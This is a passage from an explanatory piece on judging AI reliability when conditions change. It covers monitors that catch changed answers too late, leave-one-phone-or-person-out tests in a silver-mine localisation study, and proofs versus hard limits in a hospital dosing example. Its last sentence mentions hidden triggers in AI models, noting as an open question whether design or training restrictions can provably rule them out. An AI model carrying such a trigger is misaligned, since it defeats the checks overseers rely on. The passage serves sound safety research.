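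When the right answers changed, reweighting could not help, because the requests looked the same and every ratio was 1. New labelled data revealed the problem, but the systems met the target only by abstaining about half the time. After the larger change, no system could certify any threshold, probably because the new errors alone used up the permitted 10%.

Priye and colleagues also tested a monitor that checked the correct answers for 5% of requests. When 2.5% of the correct answers changed, it detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. Larger changes are easier to detect, but some harm still happens before a monitor detects them. If the clinic checked a random 5% of its doses, it would find the first unsafe one after about 100 patients on average. By then, about 20 patients would have received unsafe doses. The method of Gibbs and Candès has the same limitation because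 it widens its intervals only after a miss.

### Leaving out a phone or a person

Developers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing, so the same devices, people and places appear in both the training and test data. They can sometimes imitate a future change with a harder test, which sets aside all the data from one device or one person.

Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, compared the two approaches in an old silver mine in Germany. Satellite navigation doesn't work underground, but the rock slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field in ways that differ from place to place. Two people walked through the mine with three phones that recorded the field. Models then learned to match a short recording to one of 95 possible answers, each giving a place in the mine and, for most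 places, the direction the phone's carrier was walking.

The table shows results for 112 model configurations, each trained in three ways. Precision here is how often a model is correct when it names a given location, averaged over all locations.

| Test data | Median precision |
|---|---|
| A random part of the recordings | 99.2% |
| A phone absent from training | 79.7% |
| A person and a phone absent from training | 53.2% |

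About one answer in 125 was wrong on the random test, but almost one in two was wrong with a new person and a new phone.

Part of the difference arose because the random test was not a fair test even of the original conditions. The models worked with overlapping windows. If each window contains 700 readings and starts one reading after the previous one, neighbouring windows share 699 readings. A random split therefore puts near copies of most test windows into the training data. When Platte and colleagues started the windows 100 readings apart instead of two, median precision on the random test fell by 25.6 percentage points, although some of this drop may be due to having less training data.

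The random test was also a poor way to choose a model for real use. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 95% on it, those with higher scores tended to do worse with a new phone or a new person.

Platte and colleagues returned to the mine after 34 months and tested the unchanged models with a phone released after the first recordings, carried by a person who was not in the training data. They could reach only part of the mine, which covered 42 of the 95 possible answers. Over 299 repeated trainings, 95% of the models had a precision of at least about 39% there, compared with 2.4% for guessing. The models had learned something lasting about the mine, but far less than the random test suggested.

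The hospital could similarly test its software on a ward or a year left out of the training data. This gives a better idea of how well the software works when conditions change, but it can't show how the software would perform on patients who appear nowhere in the data, such as children if the hospital treats only adults.

### Two grounds for claiming zero

Showing that the failure probability is zero requires an argument that covers every case, however rare, such as a mathematical proof. Suppose the hospital has a trusted dosing formula, and an engineer proves that for every possible input, the software's dose is within 3 mg of the formula's. The proof doesn't depend on how often each input occurs, so it holds at the clinic as well as the hospital. If the formula's dose is also within 2 mg of the best dose for every patient, then the software's dose is always within 3 + 2 = 5 mg of the best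 dose, so it is never unsafe.

A mathematical proof can establish the first of these claims but not the second, which is about human bodies. If the formula is 10 mg off for patients with the rare kidney condition, the proof is still valid, but all of them receive unsafe doses. The hospital could compare the formula with known best doses, but 3,000 comparisons without a failure would again support only a 0.1% limit on the failure rate, and only for patients like those it compared. The proof still reduces the problem, because the hospital no longer has to worry about strange behaviour hidden in the software. Doctors may also have good reasons beyond the test results to trust a simple formula, such as knowing how the kidneys remove the drug.

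The other option is to restrict what the software can do. If the pump physically can't deliver more than 20 mg, no patient can get a larger dose, whatever the software requests. Trusting this limit requires understanding the pump but not the software. But the limit prevents all unsafe doses only if 20 mg is safe for every patient, and 20 mg could be fatal for an infant whose best dose is 4 mg.

The hospital could use a more specific restriction that sends every patient with an abnormal kidney test to a pharmacist. If the test detects every case of the rare condition, the software never sets a dose for anyone who has it, but at the clinic the pharmacist would have to set at least a fifth of all doses. If the test misses 5% of cases, the software still gives unsafe doses to one patient in 100,000 at the hospital and to one in 100 at the clinic. Srivastava lists as open the similar question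 of whether restrictions on an AI model's design or training can provably rule out hidden triggers.
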